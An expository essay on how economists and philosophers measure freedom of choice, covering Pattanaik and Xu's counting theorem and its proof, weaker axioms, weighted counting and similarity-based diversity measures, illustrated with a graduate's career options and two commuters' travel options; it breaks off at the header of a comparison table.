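# Measuring freedom of choice, and whether counting options requires preferences

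## Comparing sets of options by the freedom they offer

Economists and philosophers who study how to measure freedom of choice try to say when one set of options gives a person more freedom than another. The comparison looks easy when one voter has two names on the ballot and another has one, but it is hard to say whether a town with ten cafés and no library leaves its residents freer than a town with two cafés and a library. Much of the present debate goes back to *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), in which Pattanaik and Xu proved that three plausible conditions imply ranking sets by the number of options they contain.

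An option is one of several mutually exclusive things a person could choose. An option set, which economists also call an opportunity set or a menu, contains all the options open to a person in a situation. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik explain in *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2001) that most writers assume the person can have any option in the set by choosing it. A set with exactly one option is called a singleton and offers no choice.

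A preference ordering ranks single options from better to worse. It allows ties, covers every pair of options and is consistent, so anyone who puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. A freedom ranking compares sets of options, and places set A at least as high as set B when A offers at least as much freedom as B. The main dispute is whether the freedom ranking should depend on anyone's preference ordering.

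Most of what follows uses an example from *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010). Jill has just graduated and is choosing a career. Suppose the only careers are teaching, civil engineering and law. Jill could then face any of seven option sets: one of the three careers alone, one of the three pairs, or all three careers. A freedom ranking is complete if it compares every two of these sets, and incomplete otherwise.

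A missing comparison is different from a tie. If {teaching} and {law} offer equal freedom, and {law, engineering} offers more than {law}, then {law, engineering} also offers more than {teaching}. This does not follow if the ranking does not compare {teaching} and {law}. Foster therefore requires a freedom ranking to be consistent but does not require it to be complete.

It also matters who makes the final choice. If a lottery picks Jill's career from the set, adding a career she dislikes makes her prospects worse. If a mortal enemy picks (Foster's example), every addition can only hurt her. The literature on freedom assumes that the person picks. Even then, as Barberà and colleagues show, there is more than one sensible way to rank {x}, {y} and {x, y} for somebody who prefers x to y. Someone who cares only about what she ends up with will rank {x} and {x, y} equally, above {y}. Someone who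 cares only about freedom could rank {x, y} first and the two singletons equally, because neither contains a choice. Someone who cares about both might rank {x, y} first, {x} second and {y} last.

### The best-option rule

The first of those three rankings is standard in economics and follows the best-option rule, which economists call indirect utility. One set ranks at least as high as another exactly when its best option, by the person's preferences, is at least as good as the other set's best option. If Jill prefers engineering to teaching and teaching to law, the four sets that contain engineering tie for first. {Teaching} and {teaching, law} tie below them, and {law} comes last. The ranking is complete and requires only Jill's preferences.

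In a 1987 lecture, *Freedom of Choice*, Amartya Sen pointed out an odd consequence of this (Sen 1987). A consumer's budget set is all the bundles of goods the consumer can afford at current prices. It is a natural picture of the consumer's freedom, but standard theory gives it only the value of the bundle the consumer picks. If the budget set shrinks but still contains that bundle, the consumer counts as no worse off, even if no other bundle is left to choose. Likewise, Jill counts as equally well off whether engineering is the only career open to her or she picks it from a long list of attractive careers.

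The rule is reasonable if an option set matters only for the outcome it leads to. Jill will end up in one profession, so on this view the careers she turns down are irrelevant. Sen grants that the view makes sense for anyone who attaches no value to choice as such. He objects to a further inference, which he thinks economists often make without argument, that a person's freedom has not changed because her choice has not changed. Even if the lost options made no difference to her interests, it doesn't follow that her freedom is unchanged.

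Sen therefore separates three questions: how much freedom a person has, how much that freedom matters to the person's own well-being, and how it bears on the good of society and on which actions are right. Suppose Jill loses the option of becoming a lawyer, which she would never have taken. One can hold that she is no worse off, but that her freedom has shrunk and that society still has a reason to keep the legal profession open to her. How far the first question can be separated from the second is disputed, most sharply over options that nobody would want.

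Ordinary people do seem to distinguish having more freedom from having better options. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *Freedom Counts*, surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries about pairs of imaginary patients whose insurance plans covered different hospitals. In one comparison, both plans included an excellent hospital, rated 95% for its staff and 95% for comfort, and a second, weaker one. The larger plan added a third hospital that was worse than the excellent one on both scores. About 68% of respondents said that the patient with the larger plan had more freedom of choice, but only 25% called it the better plan, and 64% called the two plans equally good. Respondents answered both questions on the same screen, which may have encouraged them to contrast the two. Still, many said that the larger plan gave more freedom without being better, which is impossible if the best-option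 rule is read as a measure of freedom.

### What freedom is good for, and how people lose it

Sen's second question rests on the difference between instrumental and intrinsic value. A thing has instrumental value if it helps to bring about something else worth having, and intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. Freedom clearly has instrumental value, since a person with more options can often get something better, but people disagree about whether it also has intrinsic value. Sen observes that this disagreement does not follow the political divide between left and right. Milton Friedman defended free markets largely by what they produce, "the fecundity of freedom", while James Buchanan, another economist sympathetic to markets, thought that no general defence of democratic procedures could rest on their results. Among socialists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner valued individual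 choice in a planned economy for its effects on income and the use of resources, but Marx, on Sen's reading, valued free activity for itself.

The best-option rule captures only one way in which freedom can be instrumentally valuable. Barberà and colleagues list several benefits that don't depend on getting one's current favourite option. Freedom gives flexibility to a person who may want something different by the time of choosing. The act of choosing also develops a person's faculties, an idea they trace to John Stuart Mill. Someone can therefore reject the best-option rule without accepting that freedom is valuable in itself.

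Foster also considers how Jill might have come to "choose" teaching. Her society may have ruled out most occupations as unsuitable for women, including engineering, the one she wanted. A village chieftain may have pressured her until she followed his preferences, or an official may have made the decision for her. Each of these compromises what Sen calls the process aspect of freedom, even if Jill ends up in the job she would have chosen without interference. The opportunity aspect concerns the range of things she can actually achieve, assuming that the choosing itself is free. Nearly all measures of freedom of choice measure the opportunity aspect.

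Process and opportunity are not fully separate. When a society removes engineering from Jill's list, it both interferes with the process and shrinks her option set. A measure of opportunity will reflect the smaller set but not the reason for it. Barberà and colleagues describe a man who cannot become a football player, in one version because the state bars black people from playing and in the other because of a physical handicap. His option set is the same in both versions, yet one could well say that he has lost more freedom in the first.

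People who see freedom as "negative", meaning the absence of restraints that other people or the state impose, will find this a serious omission. In the "positive" sense, to use Sen's terms, freedom is what a person can actually do or achieve, whatever the obstacle. Rankings of option sets measure positive freedom more or less by construction. For that reason, *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan 2012), a survey of the formal work, sets negative freedoms aside at the start.

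### Set inclusion

With all this disagreement about what freedom is worth, it helps that nearly everyone accepts one comparison. If set A contains every option in set B, then A offers at least as much freedom as B. Comparing sets in this way is called set inclusion. Whatever Jill can do with {teaching, law} she can also do with all three careers open. Foster thinks few people would deny that an added option leaves freedom the same or greater. (Whether it always makes freedom strictly greater is another matter.)

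Ferreira and colleagues mention a 2018 laboratory experiment by Séverine Toussaert in which more than a quarter of the subjects preferred to remove tempting options from their own sets. This is evidence about well-being, the second of Sen's questions, rather than about freedom, because a dieter who would rather have no cake in the house can still admit that having cake would give them more to choose from.

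Set inclusion is also attractive because it requires no information about what anyone wants. If A contains B, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B, whatever a person's preferences. Conversely, if B has an option that A lacks, someone who likes that option best would do better with B. So set inclusion ranks A at least as high as B exactly when the best-option rule would do so for every conceivable person.

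Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, prove a related result for procedures, such as votes or the allocation of school places, that choose an outcome based on several people's stated preferences. They consider procedures under which nobody can gain by misreporting, and define a person's menu as the outcomes she could bring about by changing her report while the others keep theirs fixed. Provided that any outcome that matters to her could be her favourite, her menu under one procedure always contains her menu under another if and only if the first procedure always leaves her at least as well off as the second.

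The problem with set inclusion is that it leaves many pairs of sets unranked. Jill's seven option sets make 21 pairs, and inclusion ranks only 12 of them. It can't rank two different single-career sets, two different two-career sets, or a single career against the set of the other two. The last kind is the most awkward. Inclusion can't rank {teaching} against {engineering, law}, or even against a list of a hundred careers that leaves out teaching.

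The share of pairs that inclusion can rank falls quickly as the number of options grows. When one set contains the other, each option is in both sets, in the larger one only, or in neither, which gives $3^n$ arrangements for $n$ options. Excluding those where the smaller set is empty or the two sets are identical leaves $3^n - 2^{n+1} + 1$. With ten options, inclusion ranks 57,002 of the 522,753 possible pairs, about 11%. With twenty, it ranks fewer than 1%.

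The view that most option sets cannot be compared depends on treating set inclusion as necessary for greater freedom, as well as sufficient. Barberà and colleagues question this requirement in discussing a later theorem of Sen's on competitive markets. Sen treats a consumer's budget set as the consumer's option set and assumes that one set offers at least as much freedom as another if, and only if, it contains the other. It follows that once a competitive market has reached equilibrium, nobody can have more freedom without somebody else having less. Barberà and colleagues accept the "if" but call the "only if" extremely strong. It makes the result easier to prove because fewer changes count as an increase in freedom, and they report an example by Xu showing that the result may fail without it.

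Basteck and Lojkine reach a similar result. Under their inclusion-based definition, a dictatorship maximises freedom. The dictator can bring about any outcome and everyone else has only one option, but no other procedure gives some people more freedom without giving the dictator less. Basteck and Lojkine take this as a reason to develop measures that can compare one person's freedom with another's.

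More sets can be compared if we have more information about the options. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, describe each option by its levels on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility, where more is always better. One set then ranks at least as high as another if, for every option in the second, the first has an option at least as good on every dimension. Unlike inclusion, this rule can rank some sets that have no option in common. It still can't rank a set that offers good nourishment and poor mobility against one that offers the reverse. However, the extra comparisons depend on a judgment about which options are better.

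The best-option rule ranks every pair of sets, but by quality alone. Foster complains of the "severe incompleteness" of set inclusion, and people have understandably looked for a rule that ranks more pairs than inclusion does without using anyone's preferences.

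## How three axioms lead to counting options

In 1990, Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one rule for ranking sets of options by freedom satisfies three conditions, which they call axioms, though they did not like the rule. Under it, one set offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options. None of the axioms mentions anybody's preferences. Counting never contradicts set inclusion, because a set that contains a smaller one has more options, and it also ranks every pair that inclusion leaves unranked.

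Some notation makes the argument shorter. $A \succsim B$ means that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B. If $B \succsim A$ holds too, the sets offer equal freedom, or $A \sim B$. If it does not, A offers strictly more, or $A \succ B$. With $|A|$ for the number of options in A, the counting rule is

$$A \succsim B \iff |A| \ge |B|.$$

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many conceivable options and that every option set contains at least one of them. The ranking must be transitive, so if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.

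### The axioms

The singleton axiom is that all sets with one option offer equal freedom:

$$\{x\} \sim \{y\} \quad \text{for all options } x \text{ and } y.$$

Jill has no choice of career if only teaching is open to her, or if only law is. If freedom of choice is the only thing at issue, it seems natural to rank the two situations equally, even if one career would be much better for her. Pattanaik and Xu call this "indifference between no-choice situations". They did not know that Jones and Sugden (1982) had already proposed it in *Evaluating choice* as the "principle of no choice", which Barberà and colleagues (Pattanaik among them) later acknowledged. Jones and Sugden combined it with two other principles, under which the effect of a new option depends on whether some reasonable person would like it best, so they did not arrive at counting options.

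The monotonicity axiom is that two options offer more freedom than one of them alone:

$$\{x, y\} \succ \{x\} \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ and } y \text{ are different.}$$

A second option gives a choice to someone who had none, so under this axiom it must increase freedom, whatever the option is. The axiom covers only the step from one option to two, but it is still stronger than the near-consensus that an added option never reduces freedom.

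The independence axiom is that adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare. For any sets A and B, and any option z that is in neither,

$$A \succsim B \iff A \cup \{z\} \succsim B \cup \{z\}.$$

Suppose {teaching, law} offers Jill at least as much freedom as {engineering}. If medicine is added to both sets, the first should still offer at least as much freedom as the second. The idea is that an option adds the same amount of freedom to any set it joins, so an option common to both sets can't affect the comparison. The axiom also applies when a shared option is removed, so it preserves strict rankings as well as ties. If A offers strictly more freedom than B, adding z to both can't produce a tie, because removing z would then have to leave A and B tied.

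Suppes (1987) had already published a version of this axiom in *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*. He borrowed it from the theory of qualitative probability, which studies judgements that one event is at least as likely as another without assigning numerical probabilities. If rain is at least as likely as snow, then "rain or fog" is at least as likely as "snow or fog", provided no two of these happen together. Suppes thought our intuitive conception of freedom supports the same principle for sets of decisions.

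### The proof for three careers

Here a stands for teaching, b for engineering and c for law. Jill's seven option sets form 21 pairs. Set inclusion ranked 12 of them, while the axioms rank all 21.

1. By the singleton axiom, $\{a\} \sim \{b\} \sim \{c\}$. That is three pairs.
2. By monotonicity, $\{a,b\} \succ \{a\}$ and $\{a,b\} \succ \{b\}$. The same holds for {a, c} and {b, c}, which makes six more pairs.
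3. Since $\{b,c\} \succ \{b\}$ and $\{b\} \sim \{a\}$, it follows that $\{b,c\} \succ \{a\}$. In the same way, each of the other two-career sets beats the career it leaves out (three pairs).
4. Start from $\{b\} \sim \{c\}$ and add a to both sides. By independence, $\{a,b\} \sim \{a,c\}$. The same argument shows that all the two-career sets tie (three pairs).
5. Start from $\{b,c\} \succ \{b\}$ and add a to both sides. By independence, $\{a,b,c\} \succ \{a,b\}$, and likewise for the other two-career sets (three pairs).
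6. Since $\{a,b,c\} \succ \{a,b\} \succ \{a\}$, the full set beats every singleton (the last three pairs).

So the full set comes first, the two-career sets tie for second and the singletons tie for last. Step 3 ranks {engineering, law} above {teaching}, the comparison that seemed hardest to settle by inclusion, without using the independence axiom. Jill's preferences matter little to this ranking. She prefers engineering to both of the other careers, yet {teaching, law} offers her more freedom than {engineering}.

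### The general proof

Step 4 relied on the fact that any two pairs drawn from three careers share a career. With more options there is one new case to deal with, in which the two pairs have no career in common. If medicine (d) is a fourth possibility, for example, Jill could face {a, b} in one situation and {c, d} in another.

Barberà and colleagues prove the general theorem by induction. They first show that sets of the same size offer equal freedom. For sets of size one, this is the singleton axiom. They then assume that the claim holds for all sets of size $n$ and consider two sets, A and B, with $n+1$ options each.

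If A and B share an option, removing it from both leaves two sets of $n$ options each, which by assumption offer equal freedom. By independence, they still offer equal freedom when the shared option is added back to both, so $A \sim B$.

If A and B share no options, we can build a set C by replacing one option in B with one from A. C has $n+1$ options. It shares an option with A, so $A \sim C$ by the argument just given. It also shares an option with B, because B has at least two options and only one was replaced, so $C \sim B$. Consistency then gives $A \sim B$. For Jill's four careers, C can be {a, d}, which gives $\{a,b\} \sim \{a,d\} \sim \{c,d\}$.

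It remains to show that larger sets offer more freedom. Let F be any set, f an option in F, and x an option not in F. By monotonicity, $\{f,x\} \succ \{f\}$. Independence preserves this strict ranking as we add the other members of F to both sides, one at a time, so $F \cup \{x\} \succ F$. A new option therefore increases the freedom of any set, although the monotonicity axiom covered only singletons.

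Now suppose A has more options than B. Some subset F of A has as many options as B, so $F \sim B$. Adding the rest of A to F, one option at a time, increases freedom at every step. Therefore $A \succ F \sim B$, so A offers more freedom than B.

Conversely, the counting rule satisfies the axioms, because every singleton has one option, two is more than one, and adding one to each of two numbers does not change which is larger.

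### Where completeness comes from

Barberà and colleagues point out that Pattanaik and Xu's proof needs only one background assumption, that the ranking is consistent. Pattanaik and Xu did not assume that the ranking is complete. Completeness follows from the three axioms together, even though no single axiom would let anyone compare a set of four options with an unrelated set of seven.

The extra comparisons originate with the singleton axiom. Set inclusion satisfies the other two axioms, because {x, y} contains {x} and adding the same new option to two sets never changes whether one contains the other. It fails the singleton axiom because it does not compare {teaching} with {law}. That axiom combines two claims, that any two situations without choice are comparable and that they tie. Independence then extends the comparisons to larger sets. With ten options, the three axioms rank all 465,751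 pairs of sets that inclusion leaves unranked. Someone who thinks that a life with only teaching open and a life with only law open are not comparable in freedom can reject counting by rejecting the singleton axiom.

### Weaker axioms

Foster tested how much the result depends on each axiom by replacing it with a weaker one. He began with monotonicity, which is open to doubt because it treats any second option, however poor, as an increase in freedom. Under the weaker version, $\{x,y\} \succsim \{x\}$, a second option may leave freedom unchanged but can't reduce it.

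Only two rankings satisfy the weaker axiom together with the singleton axiom and independence. One is counting, and the other is universal indifference, on which all sets offer equal freedom. For any two options x and y, either $\{x,y\} \succ \{y\}$ or the two sets tie. If the first holds for even one pair of options, it holds for all pairs, because sets of the same size offer equal freedom. Strict monotonicity then holds, and counting follows. If the two sets tie, every two-option set ties with every singleton, and independence extends the tie to sets of all sizes. So the strict form of monotonicity only excludes universal indifference. If the weaker axiom were replaced by the assumption that singletons and two-option sets are comparable, just one more ranking would be possible, on which fewer options mean more freedom.

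Independence is more open to objection. Foster accepts that adding the same option to two sets should not reverse their ranking, but he rejects the axiom's further requirement that removing a shared option leave the ranking unchanged. On the best-option rule, {teaching} ranks above {law} for Jill, but adding engineering, her favourite, to both sets makes them tie. Pattanaik and Xu's axiom requires the sets to remain tied when engineering is removed, yet {teaching} then ranks above {law}. More generally, an option added to both sets can be so good that the earlier difference between them no longer matters.

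Foster therefore keeps only one direction:

$$A \succsim B \implies A \cup \{z\} \succsim B \cup \{z\}.$$

With this one-way independence, weak monotonicity and the singleton axiom, a small family of rankings survives. All of them count options up to some ceiling $k$ and ignore any beyond it:

$$A \succsim B \iff \min(|A|, k) \ge \min(|B|, k).$$

With a ceiling of three, Jill has more freedom with three careers than with two, but no more with thirty than with three. A ceiling of two only separates people who have some choice from people who have none. A ceiling of one is universal indifference. If $n$ is the number of conceivable options, a ceiling of $n$ is ordinary counting.

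Once an extra option adds nothing, no later option adds anything. If sets of three and four options tie, adding a new option to both makes sets of four and five tie, and so on. Under two-way independence, removing an option from both sets also preserves the tie, so sets of two and three tie, and eventually sets of one and two. This rules out the intermediate ceilings. The table shows what remains possible under each combination of axioms, with the singleton axiom always assumed.

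| | One-way independence | Two-way independence |
|---|---|---|
| A second option never reduces freedom | Every ceiling from 1 to $n$ | Universal indifference or counting |
| A second option always increases freedom | Every ceiling from 2 to $n$ | Counting only |

The bottom row concerns only the step from one option to two. Anyone who thinks that every new option increases freedom, however many there are already, must reject all the ceilings below $n$. That leaves only plain counting, even with one-way independence.

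Foster concludes that the singleton axiom is the key to the theorem. Weakening the other two axioms changes how many options count, but it never matters which options they are. For example, {teaching, law} and {teaching, engineering} tie under every rule in the table. They tie because the proof that sets of the same size tie uses independence in only one direction, to put a shared option back. Once all singletons tie, that direction is enough to make options interchangeable in sets of every size.

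### Freedom as a sum

Foster also rewrites the theorem in a form economists will recognise. With the careers in a fixed order, say teaching, engineering, law, 1 stands for an open career and 0 for a closed one, so {teaching, law} becomes (1, 0, 1). The counting rule then measures freedom by adding up the entries, which here gives 2.

In this form it is easier to see what each axiom contributes. Independence suggests that every option makes its own separate contribution to freedom, so that one can measure a set by a sum of weights:

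$$F(A) = \sum_{x \in A} w(x).$$

Monotonicity makes the weights positive. The singleton axiom makes them equal, since $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ means $w(x) = w(y)$. Setting the common weight to 1 makes the sum equal to the number of options, which is the measure in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem.

Without the singleton axiom, counting generalises naturally to weighted counting. Suppose engineering has a weight of 3, and teaching and law have a weight of 1 each. Engineering alone then offers more freedom (3) than a choice between teaching and law (2), although adding any career still increases freedom. Foster asks whether every complete ranking that satisfies monotonicity and independence can be represented by such weights. With five or more options, some cannot, which is a familiar problem in the theory of qualitative probability.

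Suppes gives an example of weighted counting in which an option's weight is its expected utility, roughly how good the person expects it to be. He calls someone who ranks sets this way a Benthamite maximizer, and illustrates the idea with a dilemma from novels and plays, whether to live in luxury with few choices or modestly with many. Because a Benthamite maximizer adds up the utilities, enough modest choices will outweigh one luxurious life, whereas no number of them could under the best-option rule.

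Suppes also came close to the counting theorem. He assumed a complete ranking of sets of options, including the empty set. Besides independence, he assumed that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, one can add options to B so that it offers exactly as much as A. From these assumptions he derived that a set's freedom can be measured by adding up the weights of its options, and that all options with nonzero weight have the same weight.

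The axiom about making up differences produces this result, as Jill's careers show. Suppose engineering had more weight than law, and law had positive weight. {Teaching, engineering} would then rank above {teaching, law}. The only career one can add to {teaching, law} is engineering, but that gives the full set, which ranks above {teaching, engineering}. No addition makes the two sets equal, as the axiom requires, so unequal positive weights are impossible.

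Suppes's result allows a ranking that Pattanaik and Xu's axioms exclude. Someone who cares only about civil liberties, or only about economic choices, can count the options in that domain and give all others zero weight. This count violates the singleton axiom, because a single option inside the domain then offers more freedom than a single option outside it. It also requires deciding which domain matters. Pattanaik and Xu avoid that decision by assuming that every option has the same weight.

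Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy derive weighted counting from scarcity. In their model, which Barberà and colleagues summarise, only a limited number of people can have any given option at the same time. The same complete ranking of freedom applies to everyone. Gravel and colleagues assume that a set always offers more freedom than any smaller set it contains, and that moving options from one person to another can't make everyone freer. They show that the freedom a set offers must then be the sum of weights attached to its options. A weighted sum satisfies the second assumption because moving options between people leaves the total weight unchanged, so not everyone can gain.

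Gravel and colleagues' assumption is stronger than it sounds, because it leaves no room for an option to add more freedom to one set than to another. Suppose one town has two cafés, its neighbour has two libraries, and people can use only what is in their own town. If the towns could exchange a café for a library, each would have one of each, and one might well say that the residents of both towns had become freer. The assumption rules this out. The theorem also establishes only that suitable weights exist, and does not explain why one option should weigh more than another.

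Foster also suggests extending the approach to options that are only partly open, so that each entry in the list could be any number between 0 and 1. He conjectures that similar axioms would again lead to a sum, with the same increasing function applied to each entry before adding, but he does not prove this.

A consumer's budget set normally contains infinitely many bundles of goods, so counting options cannot rank budget sets. Barberà and colleagues describe a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu for such sets. It has four new axioms, one of which implies that all sets with only one option tie. Ranking sets by volume satisfies all four. For two goods, the volume of a budget set is the area under the budget line, so one can compare two budgets even when each includes bundles that the other does not. But any finite set of bundles has zero volume, so a choice between two bundles ties with having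 only one, a result that Pattanaik and Xu's original monotonicity axiom forbids.

### Which axiom to give up

One attraction of counting is that it can compare the freedom of different people, which set inclusion often can't do. Basteck and Lojkine use it to compare voters under a voting procedure. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter can bring about two outcomes if her vote is decisive and only one if it is not, so the expected number of outcomes open to her is one plus the probability that her vote is decisive. The standard indices of voting power, which were developed for other reasons, measure that same probability under various assumptions about how the others vote, so counting options agrees with them in this case.

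Pattanaik and Xu nevertheless called counting a "naive principle". They regarded their theorem as something like an impossibility result, a proof that individually plausible conditions can't all be right. The axioms imply that freedom depends only on the number of options, so if it depends on anything else, at least one axiom is wrong.

There is no agreement on which axiom to reject. Sen attacked the singleton axiom, arguing that someone who can only hop home on one leg has less freedom than someone who can only walk home. Foster partly defends the theorem. If we know nothing that distinguishes one option from another, he argues, ignoring their differences is not a serious fault in counting. But he calls that informational basis "unrealistically thin". Where a person's preferences are known, he thinks supporters of the singleton axiom need to explain why we should ignore them.

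Pattanaik and Xu themselves had doubts about independence. They worried that how much an option adds depends on what is already in the set, and illustrated this with a train and two nearly identical cars. Foster's weaker axiom, one-way independence, has the same problem. Suppose x and y are very different and z is almost a copy of y. Under the singleton axiom, {x} and {y} tie. One-way independence then implies that {x, z} and {y, z} tie too, although the options in {x, z} are very different and those in {y, z} are nearly identical. Foster describes this half of independence as unambiguous, and his case for treating the singleton axiom as the key assumption depends on it. Anyone who thinks {x, z} offers more freedom, and still wants all singletons to tie, has to reject even the one-way version.

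## Near-identical options and measures of variety

Pattanaik and Xu doubted independence because some options are almost the same. Suppose one commuter can get to work by train or red car, and another by blue car or red car. The second commuter can choose little more than a colour, so the first seems to have more freedom of choice. Under the counting rule, they have equal freedom because each has two options.

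Two of the three axioms are enough to produce this tie. By the singleton axiom, {train} and {blue car} offer equal freedom, and by independence they still do after we add the red car to both:

$$\{\text{train}, \text{red car}\} \sim \{\text{blue car}, \text{red car}\}.$$

Pattanaik and Xu blamed independence, since a red car adds a lot to a train and almost nothing to a blue car. Giving up the singleton axiom instead, by saying that a train alone offers more freedom than a car alone, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose trains also come in red and blue, and that a train and a car always offer more freedom than two trains or two cars. If {blue train} offers at least as much freedom as {red car}, adding a red train to both implies that two trains offer at least as much as a train and a car. If {red car} offers at least as much as {blue train}, adding a blue car to both implies that two cars offer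 at least as much as a train and a car. Both conclusions contradict the assumption, so independence, even in the one-way version that Foster accepts, can hold only if we don't compare the two singletons.

Some people may accept the tie. Ferreira and colleagues found that a large majority of their respondents ranked sets by size when asked about freedom. But the hospitals in the comparison described earlier differed in quality, and someone who counts hospitals may still refuse to count car colours. The philosopher Ian Carter denies that variety matters independently. In *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, Cote (2021) says this leaves the link between variety and freedom unexplained. Those who think the train makes a difference have looked for measures that use information about similarity but not about preferences.

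### Counting groups of similar options

The smallest change to the counting rule is to count groups of similar options. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, start from a list of which pairs of options are similar. They divide a set into groups whose members are all similar to one another, and measure the set by the smallest number of groups needed. The two cars form one group, while the train and the red car form two, so the first commuter now has more freedom. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, later showed that this is the only rule that satisfies the singleton axiom and two other conditions, both adapted to the similarity relation.

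Options cannot always be sorted into separate groups by similarity. A bicycle is similar to an electric bicycle, and an electric bicycle to a moped, but a bicycle may not be similar to a moped. If Jill has only the electric bicycle, adding a bicycle leaves her with one group. If she has the electric bicycle and the moped, which also make one group, adding the bicycle gives her two. So the bicycle adds a group to the larger set but not to the smaller one, although one would expect an option to matter less when there are more alternatives to it.

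The rule also does not account for degrees of similarity. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, points out that a red bus has much more in common with a blue train than red wine does. When no two options are similar, the rule just counts them, so if all three count as dissimilar, {blue train, red bus} and {blue train, red wine} tie.

### Range and greatest distance

To allow for degrees, one can treat options as points in a space. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, gives the space one dimension for each measurable characteristic and compares sets by their range. The range of a set is its convex hull, the smallest region that contains all its points and every straight line between them. (The hull of three points that are not in a line is a triangle.) One set offers at least as much freedom as another if its hull contains the other's, possibly after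 shifting the other set or flipping it along one of the dimensions. A new option increases freedom only if it lies outside the existing range. All sets with a single option tie, because one can shift any point onto any other.

Klemisch-Ahlert defends using the hull partly on the grounds that people often choose repeatedly. A shopper who must buy either four apples or four pears each week can average two of each over time, so the option of a mixed basket adds little. She makes a similar point about lotteries, whose expected outcome can lie between the options. She concedes that this reasoning gives less importance to what a person can do on any single occasion.

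The range rule does not rank the commuters' two sets if the space has one dimension for colour and another for kind of vehicle. The red and blue cars lie on a line in the colour direction, and the red car and red train lie on a line in the vehicle direction. Neither line contains the other, however we shift or flip them. If we could also rotate a set, the rule would rank the set with the longer line higher. Klemisch-Ahlert does not allow rotation in general, because some dimensions may matter more to freedom than others and the result would depend on the scale of each dimension. Someone would have to decide how much colour counts relative to kind of vehicle before saying which line is longer.

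Eckehard Rosenbaum's proposal of 2000 assumes that this decision has been made. It ranks sets by the greatest distance between any two of their options, so it can compare every pair of sets, and the first commuter has more freedom as long as trains are further from cars than blue cars are from red ones. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, show that the rule doesn't need exact distances. It is enough to know which pairs of options are more dissimilar than which others. They illustrate this with four ways of travelling between two cities, whose six pairs they order from most to least dissimilar:

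1. foot and train
2. foot and car
3. bike and train
4. bike and car
5. car and train
6. foot and bike

On this ordering, {foot, train} ranks above {bike, car, train}, which seems reasonable. But {foot, train} also ties with the set of all four, so someone who can already walk or take the train gains nothing from a bike and a car. Bervoets and Gravel derive the rule from three axioms, one of which leads to this result because it prevents smaller differences from adding up. If {foot, train} is at least as diverse as each pair from bike, car and train, this axiom requires it to be at least as diverse as all three together.

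Van Hees has a stronger objection, which applies to both range and greatest distance. If political opinions lie on a scale from left to right, both rules give the same freedom of speech to a country where people may express only the two extreme opinions and one where they may express every opinion. Worse, they rank a country that permits every opinion except the extreme right as less free than the country that permits only the extremes.

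Klemisch-Ahlert had accepted the first of these results. In her view, freedom of speech depends mainly on which extreme opinions people may express, and permitting the ordinary opinions between them does not increase it. This is somewhat plausible as a remark about governments, since one that tolerates extremists will usually tolerate moderates too. But in van Hees's example the government has banned the moderates, and most citizens could not say what they think. The argument from repeated choice does not help here either, because somebody who alternates between far-left and far-right speeches has not expressed a moderate view.

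She also studied ways of combining range with number. If number comes first and range only breaks ties, three cars in different colours rank above a train and a car. If range comes first, permitting all opinions now ranks above permitting only the extremes, but permitting everything except the extreme right still ranks below permitting only the extremes. A third rule ranks one set above another only if neither criterion gives the opposite ranking, so it leaves sets unranked when number and range conflict.

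### Expected compromise

The measure in Gustafsson (2010), *Freedom of choice and expected compromise*, depends on how well a set covers all the possible options, including those the person does not have. Pick a possible option at random and find the available option most similar to it. The distance between the two is the compromise that someone who wanted the first option would have to make. A set offers more freedom when the expected compromise is smaller. If $X$ contains all the possible options, each equally likely, and $d$ measures dissimilarity, the expected compromise is

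$$C(A) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\,\min_{a \in A} d(x,a).$$

Suppose the only possible options are the train and the two cars, with a distance of 10 between the train and either car and 1 between the cars. For the commuter with a train and a red car, the compromises are 0, 0 and 1, an average of a third. For the commuter with two cars, they are 10, 0 and 0, an average of $3\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the first commuter has more freedom, as we wanted. Opinions between the extremes also add freedom, because they reduce the compromise for people in the middle.

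However, adding a near-identical option to the list of possible options can change the ranking. Suppose one person has only the train and another has only the red car. If these are the only possible options, the two people are equally free. Once blue cars are possible as well, the average compromise is $6\tfrac{2}{3}$ for the first person and $3\tfrac{2}{3}$ for the second. The second person now has more freedom, although neither can have a blue car. The singleton axiom therefore fails, and the ranking depends on how finely we divide up the possible options.

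### Weighted attributes

In *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe measure a set by the attributes its options have. Each attribute has a weight, and the value of a set is the total weight of its options' attributes, counting each attribute once however many options share it. They developed the approach with biological diversity in mind. Whales and rhinos are both mammals, so the value of the two together is the sum of their separate values minus the weight of "mammal".

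For the commuters, suppose that being a train has a weight of 5, being a car has a weight of 4, and being red and being blue, which apply only to the cars, have a weight of 1 each. Each option alone is then worth 5, so the three single-option sets tie. The train and the red car together are worth $5+4+1=10$, and the two cars are worth $4+1+1=6$. The red car adds 5 to the train but only 1 to the blue car, because the blue car already has the attribute of being a car. All three options together are worth 11.

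Under this measure, unlike under counting groups, an option never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. An option contributes only the attributes a set lacks, and the larger set already has every attribute of the smaller one. Counting options is the special case in which each option has one attribute of its own, these attributes have equal weight, and no others matter.

The measure also applies to opinions. Suppose there are five evenly spaced positions, from 1 on the far left to 5 on the far right. Each position has its own attribute, with a weight of 2 at the two ends and 1 in between, and each pair of neighbours shares an attribute with a weight of 1. Every position is then worth 3 on its own. The table compares this measure with the others, treating only neighbours as similar when counting groups. On a single scale, the range of a set equals its greatest distance.

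| Opinions people may express | Number | Groups | Greatest distance | Expected compromise (lower is freer) | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
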